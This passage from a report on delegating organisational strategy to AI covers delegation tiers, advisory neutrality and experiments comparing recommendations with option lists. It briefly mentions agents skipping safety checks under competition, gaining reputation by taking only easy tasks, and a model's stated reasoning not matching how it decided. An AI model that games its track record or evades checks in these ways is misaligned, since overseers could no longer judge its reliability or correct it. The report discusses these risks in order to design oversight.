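| Task | Tier | Limits | What goes to a person | What ends the delegation |
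|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning developments every week | Informational support | Public sources only, with a link for every item | Any incident that has injured people, on the same day | An invented source, or two important omissions in a quarter |
| Drafting options | Recommender | A problem and a set of aims that the board has written down | Any option whose merit depends on how the board ranks its aims | Serious factual errors in two drafts running |
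| Moving up to 2% of the budget between projects each month | Bounded operator | £600,000 a month; no division gains or loses over £1 million a year; no transfer that ends a job or contract | Any transfer that would pass a limit, and any month with missing data | Any breach of a limit; or two quarters in which most projects that gained money miss their targets |
| Closing a division | Informational support only, while the board decides | Cost estimates, with no access to payroll or contracts | Any change of more than 20% in the estimated savings before the vote | An outside accountant cannot reproduce the estimates |

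Weekly scanning passes the test fairly easily. Csaszar and colleagues describe errors at this tier as visible and correctable, which is true of a wrong item on the list but not of a missing one. So one week in four, a staff member does the scan without the system and compares the results with the system's list. The head of research is responsible for the list.

Drafts of strategic options can't be scored reliably, because nobody sees how the rejected options would have turned out, and experts who rate written plans may reward good prose rather than good strategy. The institute can still let a system draft options, because a bad draft does no harm until the board adopts it.

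The monthly transfers are the hardest case. Scoring and containment look good because results arrive every quarter and the institute can usually move money back, but the objective is a problem. If the system compares projects by how many targets they meet, project leaders will set themselves easy targets, and divisions whose work is easy to count will gain money from divisions whose work is hard to count. Somebody outside the projects has to set the targets, and the board has to decide beforehand how much weight to give each division's aims.

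A monthly limit of 2% also allows larger changes than it seems to. Twelve full transfers in the same direction would take £7.2 million from a division that began the year with £10 million, which comes close to closing it without a vote. The yearly limit is there to prevent this, and it matters more than the monthly one.

Even a task that qualifies for the bounded-operator tier may not need to be in it. In Gans's model, giving the system formal control adds least in data-rich areas, where the system is most convincing. If the finance director would approve nearly every transfer anyway, giving the system the final say saves perhaps an hour a month. The institute would need some other reason to hand over the decision, such as sparing the director from lobbying by division heads.

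Gans suggests widening a system's authority as it proves reliable. The institute could begin by having the system propose transfers for six months while the director makes them. But if the system does well, the institute should extend its authority only over similar decisions. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks, and five years of sensible transfers would be very little evidence that the system can judge whether to close a division.

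The decision to close a division meets almost none of the criteria for handing it to a system. The institute makes it once, it is hard to reverse because the specialists leave, and it depends on how the institute ranks conflicting aims. The board can still use a system to estimate the savings, because an accountant can check the estimate.

The speed of withdrawal should depend on the tier. A faulty weekly list can wait for a quarterly review, but a system that moves money should lose its access automatically when it breaks a limit, as Tomašev and colleagues recommend for agents that behave suspiciously. They also recommend that a system may retry a reversible step that fails, but should stop the work or bring in a person when an important irreversible step fails. There should be few escalation rules, because people who constantly receive requests for approval start to approve them without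 looking.

### Prediction and judgement

In all four tasks, the institute has the system make estimates but ranks the aims itself. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) sets out an economic theory of this division. It defines prediction as using known information to generate new information, such as the chance that a card payment is fraudulent. It defines judgement narrowly, as working out how good or bad each result would be.

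A bank needs both a prediction and a judgment about the value of each outcome to decide whether to approve a payment. In an invented example, a system puts the chance of fraud at 20%. Approving a genuine payment earns the bank £2 and approving a fraudulent one loses it £100, so approval is worth 0.8 × £2 − 0.2 × £100, or −£18.40 on average. Refusing a fraudulent payment costs nothing, but refusing a genuine one annoys a customer. If the bank values that annoyance at £10, refusal is worth −£8 on average and the bank should refuse. If it values the annoyance at £40, refusal is worth −£32 and the bank should approve, even though the predicted chance of fraud is still 20%.

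An action *x* in circumstances *θ* has a payoff *u*(*x*, *θ*). Prediction narrows down *θ*. Standard theory assumes that the decision-maker already knows *u*, whereas Agrawal and colleagues assume that a person has to work it out for each kind of circumstance, which takes time and thought. As long as this judgement is not too difficult, better prediction makes it more valuable, because working out what to do in a situation is more useful if somebody will be able to recognise that situation when it arises.

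People can also exercise judgement once and write it down as a rule, as when the bank sets its £40 figure and a machine then handles millions of payments. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines will take the common situations, where somebody already knows the best action, and perhaps also the rarest and most confusing ones, where nobody can do better than a default. People would handle the situations in between, which a machine can recognise but which come up too seldom for anyone to have written a rule.

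This usefully corrects the idea that people automatically keep the most complex decisions for themselves, but it fits strategy badly. The model's default is a safe action with a known payoff, which strategists rarely have. The retailer can stay out of a new region, but that is not safe if its main rival is about to enter.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, sort military tasks by how much data there is and how difficult the judgement is. Logistics has plenty of data and clear goals, so it suits automation. Strategy and command have poor data and require difficult judgement, so people keep the advantage. Intelligence work has plenty of data but also requires difficult judgement, so it suits people and machines working together. They see automation as risky when the goal is clear but the data is poor, because a weapon with an exact instruction and bad information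 may fire on civilians or its own side. A budget system with a precise target and patchy spending data would have a milder form of the same problem.

An enemy also has a reason to attack the division of labour. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if a system becomes good at solving one problem, a clever opponent will change the problem or corrupt the data. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), they add that good data and clear judgement, which make automated prediction valuable in business, may be missing in war. A firm's rivals also change the problem, but usually within laws and markets that keep much of the old data relevant.

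These works treat AI as a technology of prediction, but that description is now too narrow. Language models can draft a list of aims and give reasons for ranking them, which most people would call judgement. The distinction between prediction and judgement still holds in a more limited form. A model can propose that an annoyed customer costs the bank £40, perhaps with better reasons than the bank's managers have, but someone with the authority to decide still has to adopt the figure.

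### Whether strategy can be divided at all

Everything so far assumes that an organisation can hand over one task without affecting the others. Johan Roos, a professor of strategy, argues in *When AI writes your strategy, what's left for you?* (2026) that strategy "is not modular". In his view, leaders gain insight by struggling with the analysis and its trade-offs, so if they outsource the analysis, they lose what they would have learned from it. A board that keeps the final decision may then no longer understand what it is deciding.

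This is a serious objection to any procedure based on a list of tasks. Hullman's point that strategists discover what they want while working on the problem makes it stronger. The institute's directors might learn how much they value incident response only when they try to cut its budget and can't bring themselves to do it. They might have approved the same cuts if a system had prepared them.

Roos offers no data, but Csaszar and colleagues describe a relevant experiment by Kanis and co-authors. People who analysed a strategic problem with a language model considered more factors, but each in less depth, and their foresight did not improve. The model's contributions also risked overloading them with information and weakening their sense that the analysis was their own. These results are roughly what Roos would predict, although an experiment on individuals can't show what happens to a board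 over several years.

If the objection ruled out all delegation of analysis, it would also rule out the papers that staff have always prepared for directors. But when staff do the analysis, someone at the institution learns from it, and the directors can question that person at the meeting and perhaps promote them later. When a system does it, the institution may be left with only the document. Tomašev and colleagues describe a related danger, in which people who no longer do routine work lack the experience to handle the difficult cases left to them. They suggest deliberately giving people some tasks that a machine could do more cheaply.

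Roos recommends using AI to scan, generate options and test scenarios, but he objects to leaders receiving finished answers. The procedure can therefore include a check on what people learn from doing each task and who would miss that knowledge. The institute would lose much more if its directors never drafted an option than if its staff stopped copying figures between spreadsheets, which teaches them little. The directors could spend an afternoon writing two or three options of their own before seeing the system's, which would show them where they disagree.

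The objection applies more strongly to a popular, simpler rule. In *AI Will Help Formulate Strategy, But Should Never Finish It* (2026), Olenick recommends "AI everywhere in the strategy process, AI nowhere in the strategy decision", with a named person accountable for every commitment. Olenick founded a company that sells strategy software, so the first half of the rule suits his business. The rule is easy to remember and would leave the decision to close a division with the board. But Roos worries about having AI everywhere in the process, and a ban on AI in strategic decisions works only if people recognise which decisions are strategic. The ban would probably miss the monthly transfers, because each one looks like bookkeeping.

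### Pressure from speed and competition

An organisation may delegate more than its own tests support because it fears falling behind. Csaszar and colleagues use algorithmic trading as their precedent. Once a trusted measure showed that machines performed better, competition led firms to hand trading decisions to them fairly quickly. A firm that kept people in charge of each order would have lost money to firms that did not.

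Strategic decisions can't be scored the way trades could. That might protect them from the same pressure to delegate. It could also make the pressure more dangerous, because a board that sees its rivals delegating can't tell whether they are benefiting and may copy them to be safe.

A good score also doesn't limit the damage a system's mistakes can do. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Pressure to be fast also tempts firms to drop whatever slows them down. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents in a competitive market to skip expensive safety checks to win on price or speed, and want rules that make some checks compulsory for everyone. A single company can't solve this by being careful, because it would pay for checks that its competitors skipped.

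Speed is a weaker reason to delegate strategy than to delegate trading. Few boards lose a market because they took a week to vote, and much of the delay comes before the vote, in gathering evidence and drafting papers. A system can speed up that work without having the authority to decide anything. Goldfarb and Lindsay question the common claim that AI will make even war faster. They expect opponents to respond with disinformation and political division, which could make wars longer and less decisive.

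The argument from speed is strongest when the strategy is about AI itself. If companies release new systems faster than a ministry can study them, officials may need advice from AI just to know what they are governing. A committee that meets every three months and reads only what its staff can summarise by hand could make rules for systems that nobody uses any more.

A ministry that is short of reading time has good reason to have a system supply information and draft options. The shortage does not show that the system should decide, because the ministry may still have time to vote. When events would move too fast for a vote, officials can decide in advance how to respond. For example, they might agree that if a model passes a stated danger threshold, the ministry will immediately suspend its own use of that model and meet within two days. Such a rule covers only situations its drafters foresaw,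 so the automatic step should give officials time to respond and be easy to undo.

Relying on AI for advice about AI also creates a conflict of interest, since the policy may affect the company that built the adviser. Officials can compare systems from several suppliers, but those systems may have been trained on much of the same text and share the same blind spots. The faster the field moves, the less of the advice officials will have time to check, so they could end up relying most on the system where they are least able to assess it.

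## What a system should show when the decision is not its own

Officials who make a decision themselves but leave most of the reading to a system will know little about the choice beyond what the system shows them, so someone has to specify what its output contains. Governments have long had the same problem with human experts, and several institutions have rules for informing a decision without making it.

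### Institutions that inform without deciding

The best-known rule comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments. The IPCC (2010) says it aims to provide information that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its reports can include estimates of how a carbon tax would affect emissions, but not recommendations that a government adopt one. Under the principles the IPCC (1998) adopted, a report should represent experts' differing views on scientific, technical or economic matters, while differences over policy go into the record of the meeting.

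It has been hard to inform policy decisions without prescribing them. Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* describes a long dispute over the "burning embers" diagram, which uses blurred bands of colour to show how the effects of warming grow with temperature. The scientists wanted to help governments judge for themselves how much warming counts as dangerous. A reviewer for the American government thought the diagram came too close to prescribing policy, while others found it far too conservative about when danger would begin. When a later draft addressed the 1.5 °C and 2 °C targets, Britain proposed deleting its dotted lines so that it would look neutral.

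The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes the adviser's job more generally. In a review of his book *The Honest Broker* (American Scientist, 2008), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, retells his example of a visitor looking for somewhere to eat. A "pure scientist" explains what a healthy diet contains. A "science arbiter" answers the visitor's questions, as a hotel concierge would. An "issue advocate" steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant, and an "honest broker" provides information on all the restaurants. *Devaluing Science* (Adler, 2007) quotes Pielke's definition of the honest broker, which leaves decision-makers to narrow the choice by their "own preferences and values".

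In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke has no objection to open advocacy but objects to "stealth" advocates, who hide a preference behind a claim to be giving only the science. According to a review in Issues in Science and Technology, *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, he accuses the IPCC of this. Pielke also thinks a committee makes a better honest broker than any individual, because everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy.

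Jasanoff objects that collecting and organising information already involves value judgements, so an adviser who only lists options has still made choices that the public should be able to question. She also denies that more options are always better. In 1984 a British committee on embryo research, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, proposed letting scientists experiment on embryos only up to 14 days old. Jasanoff argues that this single limit helped calm a dispute that a longer list of options might have prolonged. But ministers had appointed that committee to make recommendations, and a system that narrows the options to one usually has no such mandate.

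American intelligence agencies also have to keep analysis separate from policy. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, the law requires intelligence to be objective and independent of political considerations. *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts to consider contrary information and forbids them from shaping an assessment to promote a policy.

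This rule applies only to the answers, so officials still choose the questions. Paul Pillar, a senior American intelligence analyst for the Middle East during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, later complained that the administration had kept asking for evidence of links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Analysts could answer each request honestly and still produce a lopsided picture, because they spent so much of their time on those links.

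The US Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost but makes no recommendations. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility is not even allowed to analyse alternatives to the government's policies. This restriction keeps it out of party arguments, but an opposition party that wants a forecast for its own tax plan has to go elsewhere. An estimate can hurt a bill even when the office makes no recommendation. In 1994 the American office judged that the compulsory premiums in President Clinton's health plan belonged in the federal budget, which helped opponents present them as a tax.

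A ministry could copy any of these rules into a system's instructions in an afternoon, but the surrounding procedure would be harder to copy. Experts and governments review the IPCC's drafts and argue over individual lines, whereas a system can produce an unchecked briefing in a minute. Running several copies of one model would not supply the committee that Pielke wants either, because the copies would probably miss the same things.

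### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes a similar division of work for software. He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked more than 100 people at a talk which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster, although that doesn't show that Prudence's friends make better decisions.

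Miller calls the software version of Prudence "evaluative AI" and the general approach "hypothesis-driven" decision support, because people test their own ideas against evidence instead of reacting to a recommendation. It works in four steps:

1. The system narrows a long list of possibilities or suggests new ones, without picking a winner.
2. The decision-maker chooses a possibility to examine.
3. The system presents the evidence for it and against it, and can compare it with any other.
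4. The decision-maker moves on to another possibility or decides.

In Miller's example, a doctor examines a mark on a patient's skin that could be any of seven conditions. The system highlights the three most likely. If the doctor asks about basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the system lists the evidence for it (the mark's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (the uneven shape, the itching and a recent change of colour). *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for skin images.

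Ordinary explanations omit much of this, because they usually give only the reasons for the system's own answer and against the others. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists to show why the opposing reasons matter. Trainees who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind did little better. The trainees who did best settled on an answer early and then looked for evidence against it.

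Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people are accountable and have time to explore. Most strategic decisions fit that description, but a system can't filter strategic options by probability alone, as it can with possible diagnoses. The organisation could pursue any of the options, so the system can drop one only by judging it worse, which usually depends on how much each aim matters. A strategy tool should therefore show what it filtered out and why. Miller also says that evaluative AI doesn't help determine what the people affected by a decision value, so the objectives have to come from somewhere else.

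Users also have to do more with this design. Miller accepts that people who ignore a system's explanations may ignore its evidence too, and *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that participants engaged only superficially with the pros and cons.

A Norwegian hospital project suggests that experienced users may want to compare a system's predictions with their own judgment. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed a team building a system to predict cerebral palsy from videos of infants. Attempts to explain the model's inner workings did not satisfy the clinicians, but they began to trust the predictions once a simple graph let them compare each one with their own assessment. Only three clinicians and nine infants took part, and the clinicians' trust does not show that the predictions were accurate.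 Such a comparison also requires an independent human view, which the clinicians had because the team could show them a prediction only after they had decided on further treatment.

Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, uses the term "pre-conclusive" for tools that leave the conclusion to the user, and says users should be able to direct and experiment with them. A director setting strategy might change an assumption about a rival's prices and see which comparisons still hold.

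### Showing the disagreement

Evidence for and against an option can still come from a single point of view. In his essay for *Can AI Do Strategy? A Dialogue and Debate*, James Evans argues that commercial AI systems have a related fault because they generate several lines of reasoning but select one and present it as a polished recommendation. The system therefore does the weighing that the user should do.

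Evans bases this partly on research he co-authored, which found that recent models rewarded for correct answers develop something like an internal debate, with more conflict on harder problems. He compares this with research showing that the most successful management teams argue about the substance of a decision without falling out personally. He wants systems to show their internal disagreements so that people can join in, giving strategists "a board of perspectives". He also reports experiments in which people judged information better, though less confidently, when the AI openly took sides.

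A system can also invent disagreement, because a model told to criticise a plan will produce objections whether or not there are good ones. Its stated reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. If the evidence strongly favours one view, giving the other equal space misleads the reader. The output should therefore show which objections come from people or studies and which the system invented, and how much evidence supports each one.

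A system can also use the IPCC's separation of scientific from political disagreement. Suppose two of the public AI institute's advisers disagree about whether to fund incident response. If they disagree because they expect different numbers of incidents, the system can look for data that might settle the question. If they disagree because one of them cares more about future generations, the system should pass the disagreement to the board without trying to resolve it.

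### Forecasts, scenarios and briefings

These designs depend on evidence, and much of the evidence for a strategy concerns the future. *Design sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, outlines tools that might provide this evidence.

One tool would answer everyday questions about the future at the level of a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record. A user might ask how good British AI will be in two years. The tool would turn this vague question into several precise ones, look up how often similar things have happened, search for other relevant information and estimate probabilities. It would then explain how its questions might differ from what the user meant, and could warn the user about subjects where its record is weak.

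A second tool would simulate hundreds of futures. Models would play the main actors while another model, the "game master", judged the effect of each decision. The user would get a summary of common outcomes and of moments when a small change made a large difference. A third tool would analyse public information to suggest why a government or company had done something. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) adds automated briefings, which would give someone facing a decision the relevant facts, as an executive assistant might.

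These are proposals, and Forethought acknowledges their risks. People can score forecasts once the results are known, but nobody can properly check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and a biased game master would distort every run. Guesses about motives may look more certain than they are, especially when the important facts are private. People could use the tools to scheme against others. If more computing power keeps improving foresight, the richest organisations would gain most. Forethought expects the overall effect to be positive but calls this a judgement that people should revisit.

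Because of the checking problem, a system's briefing should separate simulation counts from forecasts with a track record, and give the record beside each forecast. If 300 of 500 simulated futures end in a price war, that count describes how the simulation behaves and doesn't establish that the chance of a price war is 60%.

### What the output should contain

Together, the precedents and designs suggest nine items to include in any strategic briefing that leaves the decision to someone else. The examples come from the institute's choice between model evaluation (A), incident response (B) and standards (C).

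| Item | What the institute's system would show | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| The question, and who framed it | "Which one programme should we fund?", from the director's office | Another wording would allow other answers, such as two smaller programmes |
| Objectives and their source | Present harm, long-term risk and public trust, from the board's minutes | The board can tell its own aims from any that the system inferred |
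| Options, including doing nothing | A, B, C, or saving the money | Otherwise a poor programme only has to beat other poor programmes |
| Evidence for and against each option | B would shorten responses to incidents, but companies may not report them | Readers can test the option they already prefer |
| Uncertainty | The range of each forecast, and the forecaster's past record | A single figure can hide a doubt that matters to the choice |
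| Who gains and who loses | B mainly helps today's users; A may help people not yet born | A good total can hide a heavy loss for one group |
| Disagreements | Two advisers expect very different numbers of incidents | The board can ask them why |
| What is missing | Incidents that companies have kept private | Readers rarely notice an absence by themselves |
| What would change the result | B beats C only if present harm carries over a third of the weight | The board knows which judgement to spend its time on |

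"Doing nothing" needs its own forecast, because the institute's situation will change even if it funds no programme. Staff should help complete the list of missing information, since a system that has overlooked something can't be relied on to report the gap. A long briefing may go unread, so the institute could put one line for each item on the first page and the details on later pages.

The last item comes closest to a recommendation, because a board that has already decided to give present harm half the weight can work out from this item that B beats C. Including it still leaves the decision to the board, because the board chose that weight and can change it.

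### A worked example: 4 to avert a loss of 20

Suppose the institute is considering spending £4 million on security to prevent a cyberattack that would cost it £20 million. If the chance of an attack is *p*, the spending saves £20 million × *p* on average. For a risk-neutral board, which judges a choice only by its average result, the spending is worthwhile when 20*p* is greater than 4, so the break-even probability is 4/20, or 0.2.

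Three forecasters put the chance at 0.10, 0.18 and 0.35. The system could print the following summary.

| Line | Output |
|---|---|
| Break-even | Spending pays on average if the chance of an attack is above 20% |
| Insurer's records: 10% | Average result of spending: a loss of £2 million |
| The institute's own staff: 18% | Average result: a loss of £0.4 million |
| Outside security firm: 35% | Average result: a gain of £3 million; the firm sells the protection |
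| Main assumption | The spending prevents the attack completely; if it only halves the chance, break-even rises to 40%, above every forecast |
| Left to the board | How far to trust each forecaster, and whether to judge by the average result |

A system that printed only one probability would have made much of the decision itself. The mean of the three forecasts is 0.21, which favours spending, while the median is 0.18, which does not. A risk-neutral board that trusts all three forecasts equally should use the mean, but trusting them equally is also a judgement. The board might discount the security firm's forecast because the firm profits from the sale, or give it extra weight because the firm sees more attacks than anyone else.

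The board may also have good reason not to be risk-neutral. If a loss of £20 million would force the institute to close, the members might consider it as bad as losing £40 million in ordinary circumstances. The break-even point then falls to 0.1, so spending at least breaks even on every forecast. The system can calculate the break-even point for any figure the board supplies, but it can't determine how bad closure would be.

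The system can also show whether more research is worthwhile. If the board trusts the forecasters equally, spending now gains £0.2 million on average. If a study first established which forecaster was right, the board would spend only if that was the security firm, gaining £3 million one time in three, or £1 million on average. The study is therefore worth up to £0.8 million, provided it finishes before an attack is likely.

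### When to depart from neutrality

A strict rule against recommendations works badly in a few cases, such as when one option does worse than another on every listed aim. Suppose a member proposes a fourth programme, D, which scores 4 on present harm, 4 on long-term risk and 5 on public trust. C scores 5, 5 and 8. A system that presents D as a viable choice for the sake of balance wastes the board's time. But the member may have proposed D because it would create jobs in a poor region, an aim that nobody listed. The system should keep D on the list, state that C beats it on every listed aim, and ask whether an aim is missing.

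An unlawful option needs firmer treatment. Suppose the institute could save a year by awarding a contract without the open competition that the law requires. Listing this beside the lawful options, with its advantages and disadvantages, would suggest that the board was free to choose it, and working out the details would help the board to break the law. But the system should not silently remove the option either, because it may have misread the law or missed an exception for emergencies, and a director may later suggest the option without knowing the problem. If the law is clear, the system need only include one line naming the law and stating that it rules the option out. If the law is unclear, a lawyer should consider the question before anyone develops the option. A parliament can change the law, so its briefing could include doing so as an option.

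A grave danger that nobody has asked about is harder to handle. Miller's design lets the decision-maker choose what to explore, so a danger they have never considered may not come up. Caution can also lead advisers to leave a danger out. The IPCC's 2007 report left out some extreme and very uncertain projections of sea-level rise. As Mahony recounts, Oppenheimer and colleagues objected that people responsible for coastal cities would want to know about a possible rise of seven metres or more, however unlikely. Pielke's own example of a case for expert knowledge is a tornado approaching a crowded hall, where people would want a warning even if they hadn't asked for one.

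But if a system warns of every conceivable disaster, people will soon stop reading its warnings, and whoever decides which dangers it raises can influence the board's agenda. The board can limit both problems by setting a threshold beforehand. It might ask for a separate warning about any danger with an expected loss above £4 million, the cost of the security programme. A 1% chance of losing £500 million would qualify, because its expected loss is £5 million. The board should set a lower threshold for deaths and other irreversible harm, and require the system to give its evidence and flag any probability that is little more than a guess.

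Finally, a decision-maker may ask what the system would choose. There are good reasons to answer. The decision-maker has the authority to ask, and a refusal would hide any preference that had already shaped the briefing, which is close to what Pielke calls stealth advocacy. Miller himself accepts that a recommendation can help by confirming a person's view or prompting them to reconsider it. But the answer may end the discussion, particularly if the board is tired or divided. The system also has to use some set of weights to choose between A, B and C, and those weights may come from its training rather than from anyone on the board.

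A conditional answer addresses most of these concerns. The system could reply that A ranks first if long-term risk gets 0.6 of the weight and B ranks first if present harm does, and that it has no authority to choose between those weights. If the chair still wants a single answer, the system should name one and state the weights it used. The members should write down their own choices before seeing it, as the Norwegian clinicians did before seeing a prediction.

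## Whether leaving out the recommendation improves decisions

The case for leaving out recommendations depends on the prediction that people who receive options and evidence without a suggested answer will think harder and catch more of the system's mistakes. Researchers have tested versions of this prediction with doctors, pilots, students, investors and managers, and have not found that omitting the recommendation reliably improves decisions. In a large test with doctors, those who received a single recommendation made the best choices, although only one of the differences between groups was statistically clear.

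### Three kinds of advice about sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treating it must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that helps with this choice. For each patient, the system finds the 100 most similar cases in hospital records. It then compares the death rates under 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressors and recommends the combination with the lowest rate.

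The researchers estimated from the records of 6,928 other patients that the system's choices would have led to better outcomes overall than the original doctors' choices. The advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, such as those of patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. Doctors most want help with complex cases, so the researchers built their experiment around six such cases.

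The researchers preregistered the experiment, publishing their plan in advance. Each of 228 American critical care physicians worked through four to six of the cases, choosing among 14 to 16 treatments for each. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see one kind of advice: the treatment with the lowest predicted risk, two or three low-risk options to consider, or up to three high-risk options to avoid. Each physician also handled one case without advice. Five specialists, who had not seen the system's output, had already rated every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A choice counted as optimal if no other treatment for that patient was rated higher.

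| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | Not applicable |

The only significant difference was between recommending a treatment and listing options to avoid (p = 0.002). None of the three formats differed significantly from no advice, though the recommendation came closest (p = 0.077). Comparing the recommendation with the list of options to consider gave p = 0.14. This is fairly good evidence that a recommendation works better than a list of options to avoid, but only weak evidence that it works better than a list of options to consider or no advice.

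Even the significant result is weaker than it looks. The researchers had planned to compare the full seven-point ratings but switched to the share of optimal choices because it is easier to interpret. On the planned measure, the same difference has a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

The experiment also did not test information-driven support in its full form. The shortlist had already eliminated most of the treatments, and a list of options to avoid is still a kind of recommendation. Participants could not name a treatment and see the evidence for and against it, which is what Miller proposes. The experiment does cast doubt on the narrower idea that less prescriptive advice protects people from a system's errors.

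### How physicians improved on poor advice

The physicians who saw a recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it. Their results were not significantly different from those of unaided physicians, but their choices changed too much for ignoring the recommendation to be the whole explanation.

To track these changes, the researchers placed the treatments on a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other. They called a treatment adjacent if it was one step from the recommendation along a single axis. In 8.0% of cases, unaided physicians chose the treatment that the system would have recommended. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose it 26.8% of the time. The increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor, so some physicians were following bad advice.

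Other physicians adapted the recommendation by choosing a treatment adjacent to it. When the advice was poor, the share of adjacent choices rose from 25.5% without the recommendation to 38.8% with it. When the advice was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. The rise alone was not significant (p = 0.09), but the difference between the rise and the fall was (p < 0.001). Physicians tended to accept the advice about fluid and adjust the advice about drugs. When the recommendation was poor, adjacent treatments were far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away.

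Sivaraman and colleagues think that an unexpected recommendation made physicians reassess the patient and then move partway towards it. Some of the physicians' comments support this. Seven wrote that the advice made them think harder about the case or re-evaluate it, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. One felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". In the group with options to consider, one physician complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence", and 23 of those who saw options to avoid would have preferred to be shown what to do.

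However, the researchers added the analysis of adapted advice after collecting the data, and it covers only six cases. If the best treatment in these cases was next to the poor recommendation, a partly persuaded physician could have reached it by luck. If the best treatment were at the other end of the grid, moving towards the recommendation would make the decision worse. An experiment that varied the distance and direction of the advice from the best treatment could show whether physicians adapt the advice carefully or just compromise and sometimes get lucky.

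### Decisions under time pressure

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display describing the icing, and nine had a command display telling them how to respond. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and the harm was greatest with command displays and unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

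The pilots seem to have handled bad instructions much worse than the sepsis physicians did. One likely reason is that a pilot on approach has little time to question a command and may not be able to follow it partially. The sepsis physicians also worked quickly, typically taking just under two minutes per case, but they could reread the patient's details and choose a treatment close to the recommended one.

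Time pressure does not always favour displays without recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In each of 12 simulated cases, a voice reported the patient's condition for about 90 seconds, and the clinicians then had 30 seconds to finish. They had either no support, a screen that organised the facts as they arrived, or a screen that also gave a recommendation at the end. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

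Clinicians made significantly more correct decisions with information and a recommendation than with no support (p = 0.01). With information alone, the improvement over no support was smaller and not significant (p = 0.33). The direct comparison between the two kinds of support was not significant either (p = 0.15), so these results do not establish that the recommendation made the difference.

The timing of the answers gives another reason for caution. In about a third of the decisions where a recommendation was due, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. When clinicians gave their final answer while the voice was still speaking, they were correct 64% of the time if a recommendation was due and 55% of the time if the case had information alone. The two screens had worked the same way up to that point, so the content of the recommendations cannot explain the gap. Chance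 might explain it, or clinicians may have concentrated more because they expected the system to check their answer. After seeing a correct recommendation, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 decisions.

Another aviation study, by Zhang and colleagues, offers a possible compromise. According to the summary in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025), pilots accepted continuous support, such as an alert about a constraint at a nearby airport, more readily than recommendations, and over-relied on it less often. Combining continuous support with recommendations led to faster decisions.

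### Judging before seeing the output

Many of the trauma clinicians had decided before the recommendation arrived. Some designers deliberately have people decide first, by making them record a provisional answer before they see the system's. According to earlier research that Mastrianni and colleagues review, this can make people less likely to accept the system's advice, whether it is right or wrong. That helps if the system is often wrong, but it does harm if the system is much better than its users.

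Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured this drawback with 27 students solving difficult visual puzzles. The students answered first, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. The explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but made them more confident. The researchers had told the students that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they could have done better by trusting it more. When the AI disagreed with them, the students least confident in their first answer switched about 82% of the time, compared with about 36% for the most confident.

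For an organisation that will face similar choices again, what people learn from making a decision matters as well as its accuracy. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which people made decisions about nutrition. Those who saw the AI's explanations without a recommendation learned more than people without AI, while those who made a decision and then saw a recommendation did not. This gives some support to Roos's worry about leaders who receive finished answers.

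Reicherts and colleagues tested an assistant that comments on a person's own reasoning without naming a best option. They asked 21 people, most of them experienced investors, to manage a simulated portfolio for a cautious client, choosing from 31 funds. In one stage, an assistant based on the language model GPT-4o recommended funds to buy or sell. In another, people first wrote out their plan and reasons, and the assistant then commented on risks and gaps. Half of the group did these two stages in the reverse order.

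| Measure | Recommendation | Comments on the person's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average time taken | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
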